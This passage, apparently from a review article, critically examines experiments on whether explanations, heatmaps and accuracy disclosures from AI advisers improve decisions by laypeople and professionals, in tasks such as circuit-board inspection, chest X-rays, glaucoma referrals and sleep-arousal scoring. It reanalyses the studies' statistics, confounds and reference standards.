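In each set of reviews, the AI had low confidence on 25 but was still right on 18 of them. Someone who becomes equally suspicious of all 25 will reject more good advice than bad. To benefit, people have to be suspicious of the seven mistakes in particular, which they can't identify from the AI's low confidence.

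### Explanations, trust and responsibility

A newer experiment used much less accurate AI advice. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether each of twelve used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. The original model was 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that its advice was right only half the time. About half the participants also saw how much each fact about the car had pushed the prediction up or down. Nobody learned whether their answers were correct.

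On average, the advice led participants to switch from a right answer to a wrong one about once in the twelve cars, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times. This isn't surprising, since advice that is right half the time on a two-way question is no better than a coin flip. Any explanation that made people follow it more would probably have made their answers worse.

Matschak and colleagues conclude from a post-task questionnaire that explanations can increase overreliance by making the AI seem competent and shifting responsibility to it. People who saw explanations rated the AI as somewhat more transparent. People who rated it as more transparent also tended to rate it as more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and those who rated it higher on competence and responsibility switched to wrong answers more often. Among people who gave similar ratings for competence and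 responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent switched to wrong answers less often. The researchers say transparency has two opposing effects.

The random assignment supports much less than this. Seeing explanations had a correlation of 0.105 with harmful switches and 0.039 with helpful ones. With 200 participants, a correlation below about 0.14 could easily be due to chance. The researchers randomised who saw explanations, but they couldn't randomise who found the AI transparent or competent. Someone who already likes AI may rate it highly on every question and also follow its advice. Explanations might plausibly increase overreliance through trust and responsibility, but the experiment doesn't establish that they did.

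### Seeing the model or being able to change it

People sometimes refuse to use a model even when it predicts better than they do. In an earlier experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use a model if they could adjust its predictions slightly. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether transparency would have the same effect. The 280 participants predicted how many bicycles a rental scheme would hire out in a given hour, based on the weather, the time and the type of day. They could earn a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy, and they knew that the model was off by 80 bicycles on average.

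Before they began, about half the participants saw six graphs, each showing how one of the six facts the model used affected its prediction. The researchers also varied how much control people had. One group could not change the model's predictions, and another could change each one by up to 50 bicycles. Both groups had to decide at the start whether to use the model or work without it. A third group saw every prediction and could change it as they liked.

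Letting people adjust the model's predictions made them more likely to choose it. Of those who could change the predictions by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who couldn't change them. The graphs had little effect on this choice. Of the people who saw them, 63.9% chose the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't.

The average errors were as follows, in bicycles.

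| Control over the predictions | With graphs | Without graphs |
|---|---|---|
| No changes allowed | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Changes of up to 50 | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Any changes allowed | 96.6 | 102.7 |

People who saw the graphs had smaller errors at every level of control, by about 7 bicycles overall, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). Bohlen and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting an effect this small would have required 1,289 participants. The result is therefore weak evidence for a small benefit rather than evidence that there is none. Every group did worse on average than the model alone. Because some participants had chosen to work without the model, the first two rows partly reflect how many people used it. The last row is closest to ordinary AI advice, since everyone in that group saw the predictions.

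The graphs may also have had less chance to help than most explanations. People saw them only once, before making any predictions, and the graphs described the model in general rather than how it reached a particular figure. In the apartment experiments, the weights stayed on the screen for every decision.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

Transparency can also mean disclosing how often the system is right. Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, tested this with 645 people who had no medical training. Participants looked for cancer in 200 breast X-rays, 12 of which contained a pasted-in tumour. A simulated AI drew a red box around suspicious areas. Depending on the group, it marked the tumour in 33%, 67% or 83% of the images that had one. In every group, it also drew a box on 47 of the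 188 healthy images. The researchers told half the people with AI the percentage for their system.

People who knew it missed as many cancers as people who didn't, raised more false alarms, and were worse overall at telling images with cancer from healthy ones. False alarms increased with the 33% and 67% systems but not with the 83% system.

In a comment for the Psychonomic Society's *Transparency in AI-assisted systems impacts human decisions*, Kunar and colleagues attribute the result to over-reliance, suggesting that disclosure may lead people to trust the AI too much. Their paper also mentions the opposite possibility, that people stopped using the AI when they learned its accuracy was low. This second explanation fits the results better. Disclosure did no harm with the 83% system, whose accuracy figure gave people the most reason to trust it. With the two weaker systems, people who knew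 the accuracy performed much like a comparison group that had no AI. With the weakest system, people who didn't know the accuracy raised fewer false alarms than that comparison group.

The disclosed figure was also incomplete, because it described only how often the AI marked a tumour when there was one. The 33% system left 145 images without a box, and 141 of these were healthy, so a missing box was correct 97% of the time. Someone who dismissed the system because 33% sounded almost useless would have lost this reassurance, and might then have seen cancer in more healthy images. The researchers couldn't test this explanation because they didn't ask participants what they thought of the AI. They also hadn't preregistered the study.

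If this reading is correct, the experiment is better evidence about the effect of one misleading statistic than about transparency in general. A fuller disclosure would have included how much people should trust the presence or absence of a box.

### Random assignment, sample size and stakes

The main strength of these experiments is random assignment. Careful people and people who like computers are about equally likely to end up in any group, so a difference between large groups probably comes from what each group saw. The questionnaire results in the car-price experiment do not have this advantage.

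Online recruitment also makes large samples affordable, but they are often still too small to detect small effects. Haag's pooled estimate of the benefit of explanations over bare AI advice was 0.09 standard deviations. An experiment with two groups would need about 3,900 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size, which is more than took part in all four apartment experiments together. A typical study with 50 or 100 people per group will usually fail to detect the average benefit even if it is real. Harmful effects of the same size would be just as hard to detect.

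Low stakes are a more serious weakness. In the apartment experiments, participants received the same payment however accurate they were. In the experiment by Alufaisan and colleagues, 69 of the 300 participants left the question about their strategy blank or gave an unusable answer, and their accuracy was close to chance. Random assignment keeps such people from favouring one condition, but they still dilute any effect. If a quarter of the participants ignore the screen, an explanation that improves everyone else's accuracy by four points will appear to improve it by three. Bonuses for accuracy, like those that Bansal and colleagues paid, reduce this problem, but a small bonus is not much like responsibility for a patient or a loan.

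Most participants also had no special knowledge of the task. An estate agent would probably notice three bathrooms in a tiny apartment and know roughly what it was worth. The cancer experiment used tumours that untrained people could recognise, and made them more common than they are in real screening. A radiologist might find an explanation more useful because they could compare the AI's reasons with years of experience, but that experience might also lead them to ignore the explanation.

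## Experiments with professionals in factories and clinics

Some of the best evidence that explanations help comes from people who judge images as part of their job. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two preregistered experiments, one with factory workers and one with radiologists. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to black-box AI advice or the same advice with a heatmap, and the participants with heatmaps did better in both experiments.

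### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

In the summer of 2021, workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, inspected photographs of printed circuit boards on a screen. They knew the products and had experience in quality control. They had 35 minutes to approve or reject 200 boards, 28 of which had defects such as a missing or wrong component.

Each worker saw the board, a photograph of a faultless board of the same type, and a quality score between 0 and 100 from the AI. The researchers told workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could be wrong, but not how accurate it was. Workers in the heatmap group also saw bright colours over the places where the board might have a defect. Both groups saw the same scores.

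The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective boards that a worker rejected and the share of good boards that they approved. Someone who approved every board would be right 86% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Workers with black-box assistance averaged 88.6%, and workers with heatmaps averaged 96.3%, which made their average error rate about a third of the black-box group's. Their median error rate was a fifth of the black-box group's. The heatmap group found 93% of the defects, while the black-box group found 82%. Both groups took about five seconds per board.

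The sample was small because the shift had only 56 workers. The researchers excluded eight of them, mostly for running out of time, which left 22 people with black-box assistance and 26 with heatmaps. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the 7.7-point improvement is wide, from 3.3 to 12.0 points. Five of the six workers who ran out of time had black-box assistance, so excluding them could have distorted the comparison. But when Senoner and colleagues included all eight excluded workers, the estimated improvement rose slightly, to 8.1 points.

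### Lung lesions on chest X-rays

In early 2024, 113 US radiologists examined 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions (nodules or larger masses). Seven of the X-rays showed at least one lesion. Every radiologist saw an AI score that worked like the one in the factory, with a value below 90 indicating a suspected lesion. Fifty-two radiologists also saw a heatmap of the regions that had most influenced the AI's prediction, while the other 61 saw only the score.

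The radiologists' balanced accuracy was 79.1% with black-box assistance and 83.8% with heatmaps, an improvement of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). Each group found 90.4% of the lesions, so the improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms. Radiologists in the heatmap group had more experience, an average of 15.4 years versus 11.9, but adjusting for this barely changed the result.

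### Where the improvements came from

The published rates imply the following average numbers of errors per person.

| Type of error | Black-box assistance | With heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective boards approved (of 28) | 5.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Good boards rejected (of 172) | 8.3 | 0.7 | 3 |
| X-rays with a lesion missed (of 7) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Lesion-free X-rays marked as having one (of 43) | 13.8 | 9.8 | 3 |

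The factory workers with heatmaps did better mainly because they rejected correct advice less often. The AI was right about 195 boards. Workers with black-box assistance overruled it on about 13 of these, compared with about three for workers with heatmaps. Heatmaps also helped workers catch the AI's mistakes. Workers who had them overruled 96.9% of its wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% in the black-box group. But the AI was wrong about only five boards, so this difference is about half a board per worker.

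The radiologists also followed more of the AI's right advice when they had heatmaps (82.1% compared with 72.4%), but they overruled its wrong advice less often (50.8% compared with 57.7%). Senoner and colleagues attribute their results to experts with heatmaps being more likely both to accept right predictions and to reject wrong ones, but this was true only in the factory. The radiologists agreed with the AI more whether it was right or wrong, and they benefited because it was right about 45 of the 50 X-rays. By the earlier formula for team accuracy, the same changes in behaviour would have lowered the share of correct answers if the AI had been right less than about 42% of the time.

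Workers with heatmaps did slightly better than the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. Radiologists with heatmaps also had a higher balanced accuracy than the AI (83.8% compared with 82.2%), but they misjudged about ten X-rays on average, while the AI misjudged five. The two measures give different results because balanced accuracy counts a missed lesion as heavily as six false alarms. Missing a lesion is surely worse than ordering an unnecessary scan, as Senoner and colleagues argue, but the six-to-one ratio comes from the mix of X-rays in the experiment, not from an estimate of the harm to patients.

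Neither experiment had a human-alone group, so the results can't show how much the professionals gained from the AI's advice itself, or whether they achieved complementary performance. Senoner and colleagues added a human-alone group when they repeated the factory task with 430 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Balanced accuracy was 72.4% without AI, 81.4% with black-box assistance and 87.6% with heatmaps. Even the heatmap group scored well below the AI alone.

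### What a heatmap adds besides an explanation

The score indicates how likely a board is to be defective, and the heatmap indicates where the defect might be. Senoner and colleagues write that the heatmap adds no information "from an AI perspective", because both groups got the same score, but it adds a good deal for the worker. An AI could supply the location as part of its advice without revealing how it works, just as a colleague can point to a suspicious component without giving a reason.

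The heatmap group saw something of the model's workings but also got a hint about where to look, which confounds the comparison as a test of whether transparency improves decisions.

In the factory experiment, explaining the AI's score and showing workers where to look are hard to separate even in principle. The AI compared each board with photographs of faultless ones and scored its overall similarity. The heatmap coloured each part of the board according to how much it differed from the faultless ones. It therefore showed accurately what the model had measured, but it also gave workers a nearly complete answer to their task of spotting the differences. With unlimited time, workers could have found the same differences by comparing the board with the reference photograph. But they had only about ten seconds per board, so a hint about where to look was very useful.

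In the online repeat, people who knew nothing about circuit boards gained about as much from heatmaps as the factory workers did. Their balanced accuracy rose by 6.3 points, compared with 7.7 for the workers, and the share of defects they found rose by 11.3 points, compared with 11.0. Senoner and colleagues expected heatmaps to help because experts could compare them with what they know about the product, but in that case the online participants should have gained much less. The results fit the idea that heatmaps helped mostly by showing where to look. This isn't conclusive, since the online participants had more room to improve and the reference photograph gave them much of the knowledge they needed.

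An experiment with 220 US physicians had a similar result. Each read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI, which was right about six and wrong about two. Some physicians saw a box around the area that supposedly led to the advice. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes diagnosed correctly 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those who saw typical X-rays. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

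Radiologists on the research team had drawn the boxes and chosen the typical X-rays, so neither kind of explanation showed how a real model worked. A correctly placed box still seemed to help. However, every physician saw one of the two kinds, so the experiment can't show whether either was better than advice alone. The physicians also accepted advice faster when it came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the researchers warn that this could increase overreliance.

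A better test would add a third group to the factory experiment, with the score and a plain box around the suspected defect but no explanation of the model. If this group did as well as the heatmap group, the heatmap's benefit would come from showing where the suspected defect is. A factory manager may not care about the difference, because heatmaps reduced errors either way, but it matters to anyone who cites the experiment as evidence for transparency in general. A model that predicts whether a borrower will default has no image to mark, so explaining its prediction can't help in this way.

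### Glaucoma referrals and the problem of two models

Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short*, tested explanations that point to facts about a patient instead of parts of an image. Glaucoma is an eye disease that can destroy sight before the patient notices anything. In the experiment, 87 optometrists read test results and decided whether each patient should see a specialist within three months, within three to twelve months, or not for now. The researchers counted a decision as correct if it matched whether and when the patient had surgery.

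Each optometrist judged 20 patients, five in each of four conditions. They began without AI. The other three conditions came in random order and showed the AI's recommendation alone, with the names of the three facts that had influenced it most, or with a scorecard. The scorecard started at 470 points and subtracted points for each sign of risk. Any score below 395 meant an urgent referral, and one patient scored 342.

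The bare recommendations and the three facts came from a neural network, but the scorecard was a separate, inherently interpretable model. On a set of test patients not used in the study, the network was right 77% of the time and the scorecard 71%. If the optometrists had received whatever each model recommended, differences between the conditions could have come from the quality of the advice instead of the explanation. Gomez and colleagues avoided this by choosing 20 patients for whom both models made the same recommendation. In every condition with AI, the advice was right for four patients and wrong for one.

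| What optometrists saw | Correct decisions | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Median time per patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51% | – | – | 35 seconds |
| Recommendation only | 58% | about 71% | 77% | 28 seconds |
| With three facts | 60% | about 75% | 92% | 33 seconds |
| With scorecard | 62% | about 78% | 85% | 33 seconds |

The paper doesn't report the figures for right advice, but they follow from its other averages. Across all three conditions with AI, the optometrists were right 59.9% of the time, compared with 50.8% without it. The differences between these three conditions were small enough to be due to chance. However, optometrists were significantly more likely to accept a wrong recommendation when they saw the three facts than when they saw no explanation. Gomez and colleagues advise caution about this result because each optometrist saw only one wrong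 recommendation per condition.

Optometrists who rejected wrong advice rarely found the right answer. Judging from the averages, when the AI was wrong, optometrists made the correct decision at most about 7% of the time in any condition. In all its mistakes, the AI confused the most urgent patients with those who needed no referral. An optometrist who doubted the recommendation may have chosen the middle option, which was also wrong.

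The same figures show how much the confound could have distorted the result. Suppose the optometrists had used each model at its accuracy on the test patients, and had responded to right and wrong advice as they did in the experiment. They would have been right about 56% of the time with the network's bare recommendations and 55% with the scorecard. The scorecard's four-point lead would have become a small deficit, though the explanation was the same. That comparison would be useful to a clinic choosing between the two systems, because it would be choosing the model and the explanation together, but it would be a misleading measure of the effect of the explanation alone.

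Because all the optometrists in the experiment began without AI, some of their improvement with it may have come from practice. What they learned from the scorecard may also have helped them judge later patients without an explanation, which would make explanations look less useful than they are. The AI's 80% accuracy isn't quite a fair target for the optometrists, because the researchers had trained the AI to predict surgery, and an optometrist might sensibly refer a patient whom the specialist then decides not to operate on.

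The optometrists liked the explanations. When asked which condition they preferred, 54% chose the scorecard, 31% the three facts and 13% working alone. Only 2% chose the recommendation without an explanation, although it was the fastest condition and not measurably less accurate.

The journal version, *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI for glaucoma* (2025), states that the explanations did not improve referrals and that they left optometrists uncertain about when to trust the AI. The preprint's title could give the impression that the explanations did improve referrals.

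### Explanations of a biased model

An explanation ought to be most valuable when the model has a serious flaw. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this by giving clinicians both ordinary and deliberately biased advice. The participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, received six AI predictions, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting obstruction of the airways). According to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, 226 clinicians also saw image-based explanations and 231 did not.

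Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with the ordinary model's predictions and explanations than without AI. Senoner and colleagues, who discuss the experiment in their own paper, put the difference between predictions with and without explanations at 1.5 points, so most of the gain came from the predictions. Biased predictions lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and explanations did not significantly reduce this loss.

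Rudin expected explanations to help in situations like this, as with the neural network that picked up the word "portable" on X-rays. That flaw is obvious to anyone who sees the word marked, but a mark over part of a lung is harder to interpret because the clinician has to know which parts of the image a sound model would have used.

Senoner and colleagues suggest that the clinicians lost trust in all the explanations after seeing some from the biased model, which would explain why the good ones helped so little. That is possible, but any added scepticism didn't protect the clinicians from the biased predictions. Users outside an experiment may also see unsound explanations alongside sound ones.

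### Expertise and the chance to check

The evidence is mixed on whether experts gain more from explanations than others do. In the factory task, beginners gained about as much from heatmaps as experienced workers. Among the 220 physicians, the advantage of boxes over typical X-rays depended on expertise and the confidence the AI displayed. When the advice was right, radiologists benefited from boxes only if the AI's confidence was low, and physicians from other specialties only if it was high. Perhaps the radiologists could confirm a doubtful suggestion by examining the marked area themselves, while the others needed the AI's confidence to reassure them. Each physician saw only eight X-rays, so a pattern this detailed needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

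*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reports a benefit for doctors who aren't radiologists. But Senoner and colleagues point out that the study's explanations were annotations by experts, not the output of a model. This may therefore be another case where people benefited from extra information about the image.

Experience seems to give some protection against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment tested the effect of the advice itself, so it can't show whether explanations would have helped either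 group.

How easily people could check the explanation seems to matter more than their expertise. Factory workers could compare the marked part of a board with the same part of a faultless one, and heatmaps helped them both accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. Radiologists could examine the marked part of an X-ray but still had to judge whether a faint shadow was a lesion. Heatmaps reduced false alarms but did not help radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. The optometrists could confirm that a patient had the three signs the AI named, but not that these signs meant surgery within three months. They accepted more wrong advice when the AI showed them the signs.

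This pattern fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help to the extent that they let people verify the answer. But it comes from only three experiments, which also differed in their participants, their tasks and the accuracy of the AI.

*Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment on explanations in clinical decision support, separately varied whether the AI's advice was correct and whether its explanation was accurate about the patient. Explanations improved performance when their correctness matched that of the advice. People did worse when the AI was right but its explanation contained many errors, and correct explanations misled them into agreeing with the AI when it was wrong.

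## A sleep-clinic comparison worked through

The AI's advice was equally good with and without explanations in the glaucoma experiment, but in the sleep study by Kraft and colleagues it was worse in the transparent conditions than in the black-box ones, because each condition used a different patient's recording. They report that transparency improved performance by 18% on average, and by 30% when people used the AI to check work they had already done. Most of the 18% and about half of the 30% come from the AI's lower accuracy on the recordings used in the transparent conditions.

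### Eight scorers and four nights

An arousal is a brief disruption of sleep that typically lasts about 15 seconds. Doctors use the number of arousals per hour to help diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea, in which a sleeper's breathing repeatedly stops. A trained scorer counts them by going through a night's recording of brain waves, breathing, pulse and muscle activity and marking where each arousal begins.

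Eight professional scorers took part, all with at least four years of experience in sleep diagnostics and more than half with over ten. Each scored recordings of the same four patients from a German hospital, from the beginning of the night until 1 a.m., or about three hours of sleep per patient. The AI, a neural network, highlighted stretches where an arousal probably began. Scorers could accept its suggestions, ignore them or add their own marks.

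Scorers had the AI's help from the start on two recordings, black-box on one and transparent on the other. On the other two, they first marked the arousals without help, then went through the recording again with the AI's suggestions, which were black-box on one and transparent on the other. Their unaided marks on these two recordings gave the researchers a human-alone baseline. Each scorer went through the four conditions in a random order, which limits the effects of practice and tiredness.

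Few studies come this close to real work. Kraft and colleagues cite reviews in which only about 5% of evaluations of AI explanations had real users do their real task. A sound result from such a study would be more useful to a clinic than one from an online experiment with members of the public.

### The score behind the headline

A good scorer finds most of the arousals without marking many false ones. Kraft and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines two proportions. Precision is the share of a scorer's marks that match an arousal in the reference standard, and recall is the share of the standard's arousals that the scorer marked. The formula is

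F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

so the score is low if either proportion is low. On the two later-check recordings, for example, the hospital's own labels contained 160 arousals. The AI marked 210, and 130 of these matched. Its precision was 130/210 = 0.62 and its recall was 130/160 = 0.81, which gives an F1 of 0.70.

The researchers compared black-box and transparent assistance by dividing the F1 each scorer achieved with the AI by the F1 the AI achieved alone on the same recording.

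| Condition | Average team F1 | AI-alone F1 | Team F1 divided by AI F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later check, transparent | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Later check, black-box | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| From the start, transparent | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| From the start, black-box | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

The published improvements are in the ratio in the last column. In the later check, the ratio was 30% higher with transparent assistance than with black-box assistance. With help from the start, it was 8% higher, which could be due to chance. The 18% is the average of the two. In their abstract, Kraft and colleagues describe the 30% as an improvement in event-level performance and don't mention the division.

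A ratio can rise because the top number is higher or because the bottom number is lower, and the rounded scores in the table are enough to tell which happened. Each average in the last row is a geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two ratios.

| Transparent compared with black-box | Change in team F1 | Change from dividing by a lower AI score | Change in the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
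| Later check | +13% | +14% | +29% |
| From the start | −7% | +16% | +8% |
| Average | +3% | +15% | +18% |

The scorers' own results were therefore only about 3% better with transparency. When they had the AI's help from the start, they did worse with transparent assistance, but the division made this look like an improvement.

### What the division assumes

Kraft and colleagues divided people's scores by the AI's score because the AI's accuracy varied between conditions. If the AI did badly on a recording, people who used it there would look less capable than they were. This is a reasonable concern, but the researchers warn that a high ratio doesn't guarantee accuracy. It may only mean that people stayed close to the AI's suggestions, perhaps because they trusted it or simply complied.

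The ratio also has a problem they don't mention. Dividing by the AI's score removes the effect of its accuracy only if team scores are proportional to that score. They probably aren't, because scorers can find many arousals without the AI. Suppose the scorers had ignored the AI and scored 0.42, their average without help, on every recording. In the later check, the ratio would have been 0.42/0.66 = 0.64 with transparent assistance and 0.42/0.75 = 0.56 with black-box assistance, so transparency would have appeared to improve performance by 14%.

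Biologists have run into the same problem when they divide a mouse's heart weight by its body weight. Oestereicher, da Silva-Buttkus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking ratio-based normalization towards model-based approaches in heart weight analysis*, examined data from more than 25,000 mice and found that the two weights were far from proportional. They also simulated two unrelated measurements and found that a difference between groups in one was enough to produce a difference in the ratio.

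The unadjusted 3% isn't a fair estimate either, because the scorers had worse advice in the transparent conditions and might have done better with equally good advice. A less extreme assumption is that scorers always close 43% of the gap between their own F1 and the AI's, as the average scorer did in the later check. If they would also always have scored 0.42 alone, their expected F1 in the later check would be 0.52 on the transparent recording and 0.56 on the black-box one. Comparing actual with expected scores in all four conditions leaves an average benefit of about 11%, nearly all of it in the later check. But this figure depends on people being equally good at all four recordings without help, and the researchers have no unaided scores for two of them.

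### One recording per condition

No adjustment of this kind can isolate the effect of transparency, because each condition used a different recording, and all eight scorers saw the same recording within a condition. Arousals and the AI's mistakes may be easier to spot in one patient's recording than in another's. Any such difference would be indistinguishable from an effect of the display.

Kraft and colleagues used a new recording in each condition so that scorers couldn't remember their earlier answers. They also tried to match the recordings by the AI's performance over the whole night, but the scorers stopped at 1 a.m. The AI's F1 was 0.73 on the recording for the transparent later check and 0.72 on the one for the black-box later check over the whole night, but 0.66 and 0.75, respectively, over the hours that people scored.

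Statistical significance doesn't rule out a difference between the two recordings as the cause of the result, since all eight scorers worked on the same pair. The reported p-value for the later check implies that all eight had a higher ratio with transparent assistance, so one or two unusual people can't have caused the result. The confidence interval of 20% to 40% shows how much the result might vary with other scorers, but not with other patients.

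*Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* describes this mistake in brain-imaging research. It notes that most researchers would distrust a comparison of five people with five others, yet many rely on equally small samples of pictures or sounds. The sleep study compared one recording with another at each timing. Each recording contained dozens of arousals, but all the arousals in a recording came from one patient on one night.

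Small differences in difficulty can make an ineffective intervention look effective. Robson, Searston and colleagues (2024), in *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching*, simulated a training course that had no effect. The simulated participants compared 24 pairs of fingerprints before the course and a different 24 afterwards. When three of the later pairs were easy, the course appeared to produce a statistically significant improvement more than half the time. Lengthening the test helped, but with four easy pairs, it took up to 96 comparisons on most measures before the false improvement usually stopped being significant. Robson and colleagues recommend rotating the sets of cases between conditions or drawing a random set for each participant.

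### Two sets of correct answers

The choice of reference standard also matters because experts often disagree about arousals. In *Automated deep learning-based arousal detection agrees with ten expert scorers*, ten scorers from seven sleep centres each marked the same 50 recordings, and the median F1 between scorers was only 0.57.

Kraft and colleagues used two standards for the later-check recordings. One was the hospital's labels, which a single expert had made for each recording during routine work. The AI had been trained on the same kind of labels from other patients. The other was a consensus of the hospital's labels and the eight participants' unaided marks. To build it, the researchers grouped marks close together in time and gave more weight to scorers who tended to agree with the rest.

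| Reference standard | Number of arousals | Humans alone, F1 | Humans with AI, F1 | AI alone, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's labels | 160 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Experts' consensus | 76 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

Judged by the hospital's labels, the AI was much better than the scorers and helped them a lot, but both advantages disappeared when the consensus was used as the standard instead.

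The published counts show how the same decisions could produce both results. After seeing the AI's suggestions, the average scorer had about 47 more marks across the two recordings. About 30 of these were correct and 17 were false by the hospital's labels, while about 13 were correct and 34 were false by the consensus.

Scoring against the hospital's labels favours the AI, which was trained to imitate them, while scoring against the consensus favours unaided humans, whose own marks make up most of it. The AI's score also depended on its confidence threshold, which the researchers had set low so that it would miss few arousals. With a higher threshold, chosen in hindsight, its F1 against the consensus would have been 0.59 instead of 0.51.

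Kraft and colleagues conclude that AI assistance helps scorers follow the standard the AI was trained on. The results support this. Measured against the hospital's labels, the standard deviation of the scorers' F1 fell from 0.09 to 0.05 with the AI. This could be useful to a hospital that wants its staff to score consistently. But if the hospital's experts mark too many arousals, other scorers who use an AI trained on their labels will learn to do the same.

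This matters for transparency because the 18% and 30% are based only on the hospital's labels. In the later check, scorers generally added more marks with transparent than with black-box assistance. If they accepted more suggestions because of the explanations, their F1 would tend to rise by the hospital's labels but could fall by the consensus. The published consensus scores combine the two later-check recordings, so they can't show whether this happened.

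### Six additions to the screen

The transparent display added six things to the AI's suggestions. The scorers rated the helpfulness of five of the six from 1 to 10.

| Addition | What it conveys | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Curve of the AI's confidence over time | Confidence | 8.5 |
| Dots on the parts of the signals that most influenced a suggestion | Explanation | 8.4 |
| Chart of the signals that influenced the AI most overall | Explanation | 7.1 |
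| Line at the most likely start of the arousal | Location | 6.9 |
| Bar showing the AI's confidence in a suggestion | Confidence | 6.5 |
| Confidence level above which the AI suggests an arousal | Confidence | – |

Only two of the six additions explain the AI's suggestions. Three concern its confidence, which Bansal and colleagues also showed to their comparison group, and one gives a more precise answer. Even if transparent assistance helped, the study couldn't show which addition was responsible. One scorer said they missed the confidence display when using the black-box version.

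The explanations also showed more of the patient's data. The main screen didn't have room for every signal, and one scorer liked seeing additional ones in the explanation. A larger monitor might have provided the same benefit.

The explanations may not have helped scorers verify the suggestions. Under the clinical guidelines, an arousal must be visible in the brain waves, but the AI relied most on abdominal breathing, pulse and chest breathing. A change in pulse may draw attention to a possible arousal but can't confirm one. The explanations also may not have described the model well. The researchers used two methods to calculate each signal's influence on one suggestion. For most signals, the results matched only weakly on which moments mattered, but they matched much better on which signals mattered overall.

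Scorers also spent about twice as long in the transparent conditions. The median time was 66 minutes with transparent assistance and 38 with black-box assistance in the later-check conditions, and 36 and 18 minutes when the AI helped from the start. Some of the extra time came from the study's requirement that scorers engage with the explanations, and the difference between recordings may account for more. Time is another confound, because someone who spends longer on a recording may notice more arousals regardless of what the AI shows them. Kraft and colleagues consider the extra time justified by the large gains in performance and acceptance, but the case is much weaker if the gain in performance is closer to 3%.

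### Event counts and ratings

Doctors mostly use the total number of arousals, so the researchers also compared the scorers' totals with the hospital's labels. Transparency had no statistically significant effect on this measure.

The later check allows a better comparison than the F1 ratios do, because the researchers report how accurate people's totals were on each recording before they saw the AI's suggestions. Scorers working alone had similar average errors on the two recordings. After the check, their average error fell from 35 arousals to 21 on the transparent recording and from 31 to 27 on the black-box recording. This is the study's most encouraging evidence for transparency, but neither improvement was statistically significant, and there was only one recording of each kind.

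A nearly correct total can also hide many errors. Across the two later-check recordings, scorers with AI assistance marked 154 arousals on average, close to the 160 in the hospital's labels. Only 88 of their marks matched a labelled arousal. The other 66 were false, and in the total they nearly offset the 72 labelled arousals that the scorers missed.

This may partly explain why totals were much more accurate in the later check than with help from the start. People working alone marked too few arousals compared with the hospital's labels. In the later check they added many marks and deleted very few, so their totals rose towards the hospital's. The two timings also used different recordings, so the study can't isolate the effect of timing, just as it can't isolate that of transparency.

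The scorers preferred transparent assistance. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated its usefulness at 9.0, compared with 7.4 for black-box assistance, and their trust in it at 8.8, compared with 7.3. Their confidence in their own manual scoring was 8.4, slightly lower than their trust in transparent assistance. All eight felt that the explanations helped them check the AI's suggestions, and seven would use the system as it was or with minor changes. These answers are relevant to whether clinics would adopt the system, but people's ratings of an AI poorly predict how well they make decisions with it.

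### One scorer in eight

With so few participants, one person's habits can noticeably change an average. The scorer Kraft and colleagues call HU-5 made 212 marks on the later-check recordings without help, while the other seven averaged 92. After seeing the AI's suggestions, HU-5 had 311 marks. By the consensus, these included 75 of the 76 arousals and 236 false marks. HU-5 nevertheless judged that the AI had marked 95% of arousals correctly.

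When black-box assistance was available from the start, HU-5 looked only at the AI's suggestions, accepted nearly all of them and finished in five minutes. HU-5's total was the most accurate in that condition because the AI did well on that recording, although this behavior looks like overreliance. Measured against the hospital's labels, the AI alone had a higher F1 than the average assisted scorer in all four conditions, so copying it was a good way to get a high score.

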